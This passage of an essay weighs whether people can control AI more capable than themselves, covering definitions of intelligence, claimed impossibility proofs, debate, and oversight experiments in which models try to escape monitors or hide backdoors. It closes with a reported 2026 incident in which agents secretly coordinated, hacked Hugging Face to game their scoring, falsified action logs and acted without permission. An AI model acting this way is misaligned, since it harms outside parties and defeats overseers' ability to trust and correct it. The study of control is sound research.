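The counterexamples don't weaken the argument from novelty, because a record of managing ministers, companies and cats doesn't give anyone a well-tested theory for managing a superintelligence. The argument from strategy also survives, because besides greater intelligence it assumes that the system's aims conflict with people's and that it has the means to act on them. The counterexamples do show how people could try to make those two assumptions false, by making the system care about people, keeping it dependent on them, or having other capable systems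 enforce the rules.

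## What does "more intelligent" mean here?

Anyone who argues that people would lose control of a more intelligent machine needs a way to tell whether the machine is more intelligent than they are. Comparing a human with a gorilla is easy, but it is much harder to compare a human with a system that solves research problems in mathematics and then makes a mistake no child would make. Goldfeder (2026) notes that people who expect AI to subjugate humanity, people who expect utopia and people who see AI as a normal technology all build on the idea of artificial general intelligence. But researchers define intelligence in several ways, and some definitions are much more relevant to control than others.

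### The definitions in use

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for one measure that would cover people, animals and machines. They describe intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, such as a person, a rat or a program.
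- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess against a particular opponent is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
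- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but only 10 counts as correct on an intelligence test. Agents also score higher if they do well in many environments. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, so it scores lower than a crude program that records which action worked best after each observation.

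An agent with a high score is likely to do well on average, but isn't guaranteed to succeed in any one case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots him for it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived.

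The environment that matters most for control is the actual world, including people who are trying to direct or stop the system. Describing it would take a very long program. Even if 1,000 bits were enough, the environment's weight would be less than one in 10^301, so a system that always lost to people there would score practically the same as one that always won.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can work out K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter say that the difference between reasonable languages is small, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that any program can come close to the top score if someone picks the language to suit it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*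 (2025) rejects basing the definition on simplicity.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a system could be far ahead of people. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, it would have the equivalent of almost 14 months to think while a committee spent an hour deciding whether to switch it off. But faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for deliveries and experiments. If a tenth of a project's original time is spent on such waiting, the whole project would go only about ten times as fast.

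Bostrom's *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organization. The economist Glen Weyl uses the word more broadly, and says in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Bostrom's version might have a weakness that a single fast mind would not, because people could try to cut the connections between its members. A *quality superintelligence* has better thoughts, including some that no human could have in any amount of time. This kind seems the hardest to control, because people couldn't check its work by taking more time or hiring more reviewers.

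The computer scientist François Chollet defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. If one player masters an unfamiliar game in ten minutes and another needs ten thousand hours, the first is more intelligent, even if both end up equally good. A system that is intelligent in this sense could quickly figure out a new safeguard. A system that scores low could still be dangerous, because a slow learner that had practiced a million break-ins during training could be very good at breaking in.

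Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into *prediction*, working out what will happen, and *steering*, finding actions that bring about a chosen result. A driver predicts that the lights ahead will turn red and steers by taking another road. They point out that good predictors tend to agree because they are predicting the same world, whereas good steerers can pursue entirely different results. This is why they don't expect a system to want what people want just because it understands the world better. Their definition is also the closest of the four to control, since anything that steers the world better than people do already has much of what it needs to decide what happens.

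### Ranking minds without a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that no single scale of intelligence exists. They too define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they see no principled way to decide how much each of the many goals and environments should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible one would give a very different number.

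They think people usually hide this choice by treating human strengths as the standard. Humans can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would seem unintelligent if judged by a dolphin's skills. IQ tests don't solve the problem, because although puzzle-solving may go together with other abilities in humans, language models already score above the human average on such tests, and nobody takes this as proof that the models can do everything an above-average human can.

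Suppose system A scores 0.9 in mathematics and 0.4 in negotiation, while system B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Which system has the higher overall score depends on how the two skills are weighted.

| System | Mathematics | Negotiation | Total if mathematics counts 0.7 and negotiation 0.3 | Total with the weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
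| C | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

A leads under the first weights and B under the second. They tie when mathematics counts for four sevenths of the total, and we can't determine from the systems themselves whether it should count for more or less. Anyone who says that A is simply more intelligent has chosen weights that favor A, perhaps without noticing.

System C beats A and B at both abilities, so it comes out ahead whatever the weights. Someone who fears losing control can therefore drop the single scale and claim only that some future system will be better than people at every ability that matters for keeping control. Alexander's reply to Pinker, that later models will at some point pass humans, requires only this claim.

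Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any system will pass humans at virtually everything. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, as long as it works so differently from a human brain. But to stay in control, people would need to keep an advantage in abilities that help them control AI. Being better only at judging poetry wouldn't help much, but manual dexterity, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel list among the things AI systems still struggle with, might help a great deal.

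A system that is much better than people at finding flaws in software might be able to escape their control if they rely on software to contain it, even if it isn't better at everything.

### Intelligence and power

The argument from greater intelligence faces a dilemma over what "intelligence" means. If it means success at cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems, writing programs and answering exam questions, then tests can show that a machine is more intelligent than people. But a machine could be more intelligent in this sense without having power over people, just as the best mathematician in the country could be in prison and unable to open the door.

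Intelligence could instead mean the ability to get one's way. A machine more intelligent than humanity would then, by definition, get its way against humanity. Calling a future machine more intelligent in this sense therefore assumes the conclusion, and no exam result could show that the description fits. The argument can seem to work because people prove that machines are becoming more intelligent in the first sense, then draw a conclusion that requires the second.

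Narayanan and Kapoor, who also criticized extinction estimates, raise a similar objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it hard to think clearly about advanced AI, according to the passage Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, reports that they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They prefer to speak of *capability* and *power*, defining power as the ability to modify one's environment. Society can let capability grow while limiting power, for example by deciding which accounts, machines and payments a system may use. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

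Human history supports the distinction between intelligence and power. People with brains much like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years with only simple tools, so they had much less power than we do despite similar intelligence. But even simple tools were often enough to overcome large mammals.

In a follow-up essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they don't expect self-improving AI to escape these limits, and even say that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't look particularly hard. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by redesigning itself. This is true of a law or a shortage of electricity. The argument is less reassuring for a password, an access rule or an employee who has to approve each payment. These are also outside the system, but it could get past them by becoming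 better at hacking or persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI much more advanced than today's, but say they don't know what comes after it, just as people at the start of the industrial revolution couldn't have foreseen computers.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the one about superintelligence. The two sides disagree partly about how far it is possible to exceed human ability. Alexander argues that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded perfect forecasting, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that biology doesn't fix human ability. People forecast elections with polls, statistics and computers, and better AI will give them better tools, so the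 fair comparison is between an AI system and a trained team with those tools.

They are right to compare AI with people who have AI tools, but the comparison becomes less reassuring as the tools improve. In chess, a strong player working with a program now adds little to what the program can do alone. If the same happens in computer security, most of the ability of people with AI tools will come from the tools, and people will have to trust those tools.

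### Arguing from particular abilities

People who expect machines to win can avoid the dilemma by naming the abilities they have in mind. A later chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six that would matter in a takeover: improving AI itself, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Carlsmith's six-step estimate uses a shorter list. The argument then has two premises: that a system is much better than people at one or more of these things, and that in the present world this advantage would let it evade direction, correction and shutdown. Neither is true by definition, and people can collect evidence on both.

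Hacking is the skill most directly connected to control, because people contain AI systems mostly with software. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 showed that AI systems can use this skill to get past external limits that people have set.

Forecasting and persuasion are more contested. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think a good team with simple tools already gets nearly everything out of the available data, and the rest is chance. If they are right, the argument from strategy is weaker, since even a superintelligence couldn't foresee how governments would respond to it years later. But a system trying to avoid notice might not need to see that far. It would probably benefit more from short-term predictions, such as which log file an engineer will skip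 that night, and this is a different task from predicting an election.

Their other prediction was that AI would do no better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests, so the prediction may still be correct as worded. But it leaves out the easier cases, in which an AI system could offer people something they want, such as profits for a company or a cure for a patient, as the adult does with candy in Hinton's story.

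A system that was good enough at the first ability on Bostrom's list, improving AI, could give itself the other five. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. For example, keeping up the pace at which chips improve takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A single slow stage, such as building a factory, can also delay everything else. He also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in Elo rating.

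The lack of a scale is a problem for Thorstad as well as for the people he criticizes. Elo ratings measure odds, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points to a program's rating. The rating then rises linearly with each step, but the program's odds against any fixed opponent multiply by about 3.2 each time, which is exponential growth. Anyone who says that intelligence will or won't explode therefore has to name the unit first. Thorstad's arguments about scarce ideas and slow stages don't depend on the unit, and they remain good reasons to doubt a very sudden takeoff.

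### The uneven abilities of 2026

AI has most clearly surpassed human ability in mathematics. Klainerman says OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on the day Coxon made his warnings public. As many as 10,000 agents reportedly worked on it together. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts, some on other famous problems. Mathematicians are still checking them. One group has found discrepancies between the Navier–Stokes argument and the computer-checked version meant to confirm it, though Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct.

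He doesn't accept that they make the machines more intelligent than mathematicians. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, plays both far better than the engineers who built it, and he asks whether anyone would call it more intelligent than they are. He thinks the usual measures leave out the ability to choose worthwhile goals and to judge when to persist, change direction or give up. They also leave out the ability to question a problem's assumptions and invent a concept that changes the problem. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions, and his idea transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks AI systems are learning to produce proofs like Abel's, but he sees no evidence yet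 that they can invent concepts like Galois's.

One of Klainerman's reasons is that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that came before an idea was put into words. This point is weaker than it used to be, because developers now also train models on the models' own attempts to solve problems, as he mentions in a note. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible.

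Nobody yet has a good way to settle their disagreement. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which assesses proofs by AI systems, describes finding good conjectures and concepts as at least as important as writing proofs, but proposes no concrete way to measure how well AI does it. Any claim that AI has passed mathematicians, or that it can't, therefore depends partly on a skill that nobody has tested.

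Even if Klainerman is right, some of the abilities he says AI lacks matter more for control than others. An AI system might need the originality of a Galois to invent a completely new kind of AI, which is why Klainerman's argument counts against a runaway cycle of self-improvement. It wouldn't need that originality to copy itself to another computer or deceive an auditor, since people with no gift for mathematics do similar things every day. It also wouldn't need to choose a worthwhile goal, because people are afraid of a system that pursues a bad goal well. But carrying out a long plan against people who are fighting back would require judgment about when to persist and when to change course.

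Some evidence suggests that current systems lack that kind of judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't show much about AI in general, but they fit Klainerman's picture of a system that does technical work very well and is less reliable at judging whether it is any good.

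Test scores can also change without any change in the model. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must discover the rules. Humans can solve all of the environments, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to a task). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what information the model has available as it works.

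Both scores are correct. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, because every model gets the same harness. But 99.9% is more relevant to whether people can contain a system, since the system's owner, or a thief, can run it with whatever software works best. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people owe much of their ability to their tools, and this seems to be true of AI systems too. A safety test that gives a system poor tools may therefore make it look less dangerous than it is.

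People can exploit the unevenness of an AI system's abilities while it lasts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe image-recognition programs that mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that these programs respond to real patterns in the data that people can't perceive. A guard who knew of such a weakness could use it against a system that was trying to escape. But people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and a system that learns from human writing has plenty of material for finding them. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 62.7% took about six months, so a safeguard that relies on something AI systems are bad at may not work for long.

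## Has anyone shown that a more capable system cannot be controlled?

Some researchers say they have proved mathematically that people can't control a superintelligence, but the published proofs establish much less than their titles suggest. A sound proof would make the disputes about gorillas, corporations and the meaning of intelligence unnecessary, because it would apply no matter how people built the system.

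### Containment and the halting problem

The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It relies on a result about ordinary computer programs that Turing proved in 1936.

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that counts upward from 1 until it reaches a number below 1. It can be very hard to tell whether a program will finish. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

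Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, called Checker, a programmer could use it to build a second program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If Checker's answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Checker predicts, so Checker is wrong about at least this program.

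Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to harm:

1. Take any program that does no harm by itself, and add a command at the end that harms people.
2. The combined program harms people only if the original program stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful command.
3. A procedure that could always tell whether a program is harmful could therefore also tell whether the original program stops.
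4. No procedure can do that for every program, so no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is harmful.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. It applies to a program written by a child as much as to a superintelligence, and even a superintelligence couldn't detect harm in every program that a person might write. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice. In 1953, Rice showed that the same limit applies to any property of what programs do, provided some programs have it and others don't. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it always plays legal chess moves, but programmers still write chess programs that do.

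They can do this because they only have to understand their own program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) applied the halting problem to military robots. It likewise notes that a would-be Checker must fail on infinitely many programs but can still be right about others.

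Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard the problem is with an example that now also shows how people can get around it. Among all very simple computers with a given number of internal states, the *busy beaver* is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody knew for certain which five-state machine was the busy beaver, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals settled the five-state case, largely by finding methods that suited particular kinds of machine. The group still has no method for every number of states, and some six-state machines may be beyond present mathematics.

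Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that people need to check only one program. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its own work, so checking it would mean checking all of them. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program step by step, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for what they choose to calculate. Alfonseca and colleagues think a restricted system would be of little use. Engineers can verify programs for tasks such as scheduling trains, but a system meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a full programming language and data about the whole world. They may be right, but developers could still build a checkable system if they accepted that it would be less useful.

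People who want to be safe also don't need a procedure that is always right. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping every harmful program and letting every harmless one run. The second requirement makes containment impossible. A cautious operator could refuse to run any program that didn't come with a proof of safety, which would block many harmless programs but never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in the best case people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". It would be consistent with the theorem for all of those errors to be harmless programs that were blocked.

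A typical language model always halts, because it does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word it produces and its operator can limit the number of words. The main difficulty with today's AI systems is that nobody knows how to tell from that arithmetic whether the words will do harm. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice, and considers this a serious source of risk.

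### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy, whose estimate of extinction risk is among the highest, makes a broader case that controlling AI is impossible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he observes that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, and argues that people can't be completely certain of having both safety and control.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining what a self-driving car does when its passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because it calculates that the passenger could use a workout. He argues that each kind gives up some safety,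 some control or both.

His proof against explicit control is a paradox. Someone gives an AI system the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. So no system can follow every order. This is true, but it is also true of soldiers, and it doesn't stop generals from controlling armies. To control a system, people must be able to direct, correct and stop it. A system that did nothing when it received a contradictory order would still be under control.

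The conflict between safety and control is more realistic, since an obedient car will drive off a cliff if its passenger insists. Yampolskiy also points out that an obedient AI system will serve malicious people, but in that case people are misusing a system that is under control.

He also reprints a short proof that nobody can control all advanced AI. However safe a program is, someone can copy it, remove its safeguards and release the new version. People already do this to models whose developers publish the *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training. This is a good reason to worry about publishing very capable models, but the proof depends on what people do with AI and would work just as well if AI were no more intelligent than humans.

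Yampolskiy accepts that people could give up some capability for some control, and that the result might "present only a limited degree of risk". He doesn't think this is good enough when humanity's existence is at stake, where he says there is no partial safety. That claim is hard to accept, because a 20% chance of extinction is far worse than a 0.1% chance, even though neither is zero. His proofs support only the weakest of the three conclusions about control, that it isn't assured.

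### Ashby's law

Yampolskiy also cites the *law of requisite variety*, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. *Variety* means the number of different states something can be in. According to *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), a controller needs at least as much variety as the thing it controls, so if that thing has ten states, the controller must be able to respond appropriately to all ten.

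Suppose a machine can develop 12 different faults and its operator has only three responses. If each response turns different faults into different results, at least four results remain possible (12 divided by 3). To get the same good result every time, the operator needs 12 responses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a heating system that is too weak to keep a room warm in a blizzard. It also points out that only what a controller will do counts, not everything it can do. If a guard has an alarm button but never presses it, the button doesn't count as a response.

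Some researchers have generalized the law to say that a controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. Roger Conant and Ashby later proved that, under certain assumptions, the best simple controller of a system has to be a model of that system. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one.

But the calculation with the 12 faults works only if different faults lead to different results under the same response, and often they don't. A controller needs to match only the differences that affect the result it has to control. A computer can be in more states than there are atoms in the universe, but unplugging it turns it off in all of them. Drivers can stop a car with one pedal, though most couldn't draw a model of the engine.

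People can also reduce the variety they have to deal with. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, Yampolskiy himself once suggested letting a confined AI system answer only yes or no. A system that gives one such answer a day can still mislead people, but it has far fewer ways to do so than one with access to the internet.

Ashby's law is more worrying when a system is looking for ways around its restraints, because each new way is like a new fault that the operator needs a response to. If the system has already copied itself to a thousand other computers, pulling out one plug no longer deals with every fault. The law explains why a resourceful opponent is hard to control, but it doesn't establish whether a superintelligence would be an opponent or whether people would leave it so many options.

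### When checking is easier than producing

Mathematics also supports the hope that a less capable party can oversee a more capable one, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but a pocket calculator can confirm in a fraction of a second that 89 × 97 = 8,633. That check is equally reliable however intelligent the person who found the numbers is. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that many problems have solutions that are far harder to find than to check.

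The clearest case is a *formal proof*, in which the author writes every step in a precise language and each line must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Suppose the first line is "Every even number above 2 can be divided by 2", the second is "10 is an even number above 2", and the third is "10 can be divided by 2". A program can confirm the third line just by matching the pattern "every A is B, x is A, so x is B", without any information about what a number is. A longer proof might have millions of lines, but the program checks them one at a time the same way. The online group that settled the five-state busy beaver had a program check its proof like this.

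A checker of this kind can be quite a short program, and it can check a superintelligence's proof even if no human could follow it. It is also very hard to get a false proof past the checker, because persuasion and persistence have no effect on it and a false proof will contain at least one line that breaks the rules. So a weaker party can sometimes check a stronger one despite a large gap in intelligence.

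This works only if the checker and the computer it runs on function properly, the AI system can't tamper with them, and people choose the right statement to prove. The mathematicians who found discrepancies between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes argument and its computer-checked version ran into trouble with the last condition, because a checker confirms only the version it receives.

The hardest condition to meet is that people must be able to write what they want in the precise language. Engineers can do this for some kinds of safety. For example, they have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. But nobody knows how to write "this economic plan will not leave humanity disempowered" in a form that a proof checker could use.

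### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in short statements while a human decides which has given the most true and useful information. The judge may be much less capable than either debater, but each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

For example, suppose one debater gives a total for a list of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. The other debater says the total is wrong. The first then has to give a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the original total. If the original total was wrong, at least one of the new totals must be wrong too, so the second debater picks a half with a wrong total and asks for it to be split again. After ten splits only one number is left, and the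 judge looks it up in the list. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number instead of adding all 1,024. If the original total was right, the first debater can give correct totals every time, and the second will never find an error.

Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory that computers need to solve them. A judge who can only check a finished answer, in a reasonable amount of time, can settle the questions in a class called NP, where a correct "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check, such as the factors of 8,633. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is far larger than NP. It includes questions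 such as who can force a win in many board games, and in a debate about such a question the judge needs to see only one line of play instead of all of them.

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), found that debate needs very little of the judge's time, because the number of checks the judge makes grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, as it does in the sum. A list of about a million numbers would take 20 splits, twice as many as a list of 1,024.

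These results assume that the debaters are trying to beat each other, that the judge gets the small steps right, and that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. The last assumption may not be true. A dishonest debater could present an argument with a thousand steps, knowing that one of them must be false but not which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to show the judge which step is false. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules that allow an honest debater to win without much more computing power than its opponent. Their result requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in judging the steps don't change the conclusion. Many arguments about politics or war probably aren't stable.

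Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing a few pixels to a simple image classifier. When the classifier saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The gains have been smaller with people and language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews two studies in which human debaters did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Debate between language models helped when they had read a text that the judge hadn't, but otherwise it was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly. In another experiment, training models to debate improved accuracy by about 4%.

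This matters because a superintelligence's advantage would be mainly in its reasoning, rather than in having read something people hadn't. Debate can help a judge who hasn't read a story, because the judge can understand quotations from it. Hearing two sides may help little if the judge can't follow the reasoning. The same review mentions an earlier suggestion that judges need some minimum level of ability before debate helps them at all.

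### Measuring oversight across a gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play games in which a *Guard* tries to keep control and a *Houdini* tries to get around it. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A model rated 400 points above another should win about 10 out of 11 votes against it. They then used the game results to give each model two more ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini.

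Engels and colleagues expected these ratings to stay flat until a model was able to play at all, rise with general ability, and then level off once no better play was possible. They tested this with a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who stops on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. Once models had found this strategy, more intelligence didn't help them play better. If controlling AI were like this game, a Guard could match a superintelligence, but they found different patterns in four more realistic games.

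| Game | The Guard succeeds if | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find and vote out the one secret killer among them | Both sides improve, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector catches a hidden fault that another model put in a program | Models that hide faults improve more than inspectors | 10.0% |
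| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a story that a third model narrates | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly change | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate is much higher than the other rates but close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a Guard that acted at random would almost never win.

These percentages are estimates rather than results of games between models 400 points apart. They assume that people use *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 91% chance against a Houdini with the same general rating, a 76% chance if the Houdini is 200 points ahead, and a 50% chance if it is 400 points ahead. One step of 400 points succeeds half the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed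 slightly more often, 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). With three steps the chance drops to 56%, because the added risk of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. The researchers found that a single step was best when the Houdini already had the advantage at equal ability.

They also calculated how long control would last if people had to pass such a test repeatedly. If each generation of AI brought a 10% risk of permanent loss of control, and a new generation arrived every year, humanity's chance of still being in control would fall to 50% in about six and a half years.

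The low success rates are poor estimates of the chance of controlling a superintelligence. Engels and colleagues asked ordinary models to play deceptive roles, and overseeing them may be quite different from overseeing a system that learned in training to deceive people. An AI that can describe a clever escape in a story may not be able to carry it out. The hidden faults in the programs were often obvious to humans. When stronger models did better at hiding them, it was because their altered programs were more likely to work, not because they were better at fooling the inspector. The Guards were also at a disadvantage that a real company could avoid by combining an inspector with several monitors, an off switch and limits on the AI's permissions.

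Other limits make the results not pessimistic enough. A superintelligence might be much more than 400 points ahead, and the estimated success rates fall as the gap grows. The ratings also put general ability on a single scale, which is problematic, and the votes behind them partly reward answers that people like. The most useful finding seems to be that the same gap has very different effects in different games, so people may be able to choose ways of overseeing AI in which greater intelligence helps the overseer more than the system being overseen.

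Older experiments tested whether a weak model could train a stronger one. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which made many mistakes. On language tasks, the stronger model performed well above its teacher and close to the level of GPT-3.5. By 2024, others had tried the approach with image-recognition models and analyzed mathematically when it works. The results are encouraging because they suggest that a strong model can learn what a weak teacher means and ignore some of the teacher's mistakes. But the stronger model in these experiments had no aims that conflicted with its teacher's, so the results are evidence about alignment more than about control.

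### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is evidence from outside a laboratory game. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one it used only for internal research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company ran these tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

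About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it. The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries, though all of these falsifications were small tests.

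METR's investigators used data that OpenAI gave them and relied heavily on AI agents to read it. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the agents they were investigating had got into other systems, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators.

Neither report compares the agents directly with humans, but the agents don't seem to have been superior to people in every respect. They misunderstood their own test. Many already had answers that the scoring system would have accepted, so days of hacking gained them nothing. They also disrupted one another's work. One agent realized it had no permission for its next step but went ahead because another agent had posted "GO".

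So AI systems can get outside their operators' control without being more generally intelligent than people. These agents were good at hacking, there were hundreds of them, and they kept going for days when a person would probably have given up. This fits the argument from particular abilities better than the argument from general intelligence.

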